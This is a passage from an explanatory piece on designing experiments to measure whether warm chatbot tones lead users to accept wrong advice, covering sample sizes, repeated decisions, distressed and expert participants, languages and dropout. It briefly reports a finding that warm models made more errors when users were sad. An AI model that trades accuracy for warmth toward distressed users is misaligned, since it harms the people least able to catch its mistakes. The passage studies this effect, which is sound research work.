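It takes many more people to find out whether warmth matters more when tracking is good. This question concerns an interaction, the difference between two differences:

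interaction = (warm − plain, good tracking) − (warm − plain, poor tracking)

Each of the four percentages adds its own random error, so detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 770 people per version, or 3,080 in total, four times as many as before. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 12,300 in total. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone and agreement had 804 people. A trial of that size with a yes-or-no outcome would detect a 10-point interaction only about 30% of the time.

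Asking each person to make several decisions reduces these numbers. If everyone receives m pieces of wrong advice, and their responses to any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed is:

people = 3,080 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With four pieces of wrong advice per person and a correlation of 0.3, about 1,460 people would be enough. Including correct advice as well would not require more participants. However, participants who spot one mistake may distrust all later advice, so the order should vary between people, and each person's first decision should also be analyzed separately.

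A developer that wants to show that a new tone is safe can't rely on a small trial, which can easily miss a real effect. Ruling out a rise of more than 5 percentage points above 40% would take about 1,190 people per group, assuming that the tone makes no difference and using a one-sided 5% test. That is a large sample for a psychology experiment but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

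### Users and conditions to include

A trial with calm, healthy volunteers might miss the people most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more errors when users were sad, but nobody knows whether sad users are also more likely to accept those errors. Researchers shouldn't frighten participants to find out, but they could recruit people who are already distressed, such as patients waiting for test results, and have a clinician available while those people make decisions about the invented illness.

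The trial should also include experts. A doctor may recognise bad advice whatever its tone, in which case warmth would do little harm. But doctors might rely on a chatbot more when they are tired or working outside their own specialty. Comparing doctors with lay users would show whether knowledge protects people from bad advice or only makes them more confident.

Warmth also needs separate testing in each language and culture. A first name and an emoji may seem kind in one country and disrespectful in another, so native speakers should write and rate the warm replies instead of translating English ones. The trial can't test every combination of language, distress and expertise at full size, because testing each additional interaction would require thousands more people. It is more practical to run the main trial first, then repeat it in the groups where a mistake would do the most harm.

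Repeated use is the hardest condition to test. Participants would have to use one version of a chatbot for months and occasionally make decisions that show whether they still notice wrong advice. If a fifth of them dropped out, researchers who needed 3,080 people to finish the trial would have to recruit 3,850. They would also have to check whether dropout differed between versions, since people who dislike a cold chatbot may stop using it.

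The model could also become outdated before such a trial ended. Anthropic published documents on Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Researchers would need a developer to keep one model unchanged throughout the trial. They could then run a shorter trial on each new release to check whether the effect of warmth is still about the same size.
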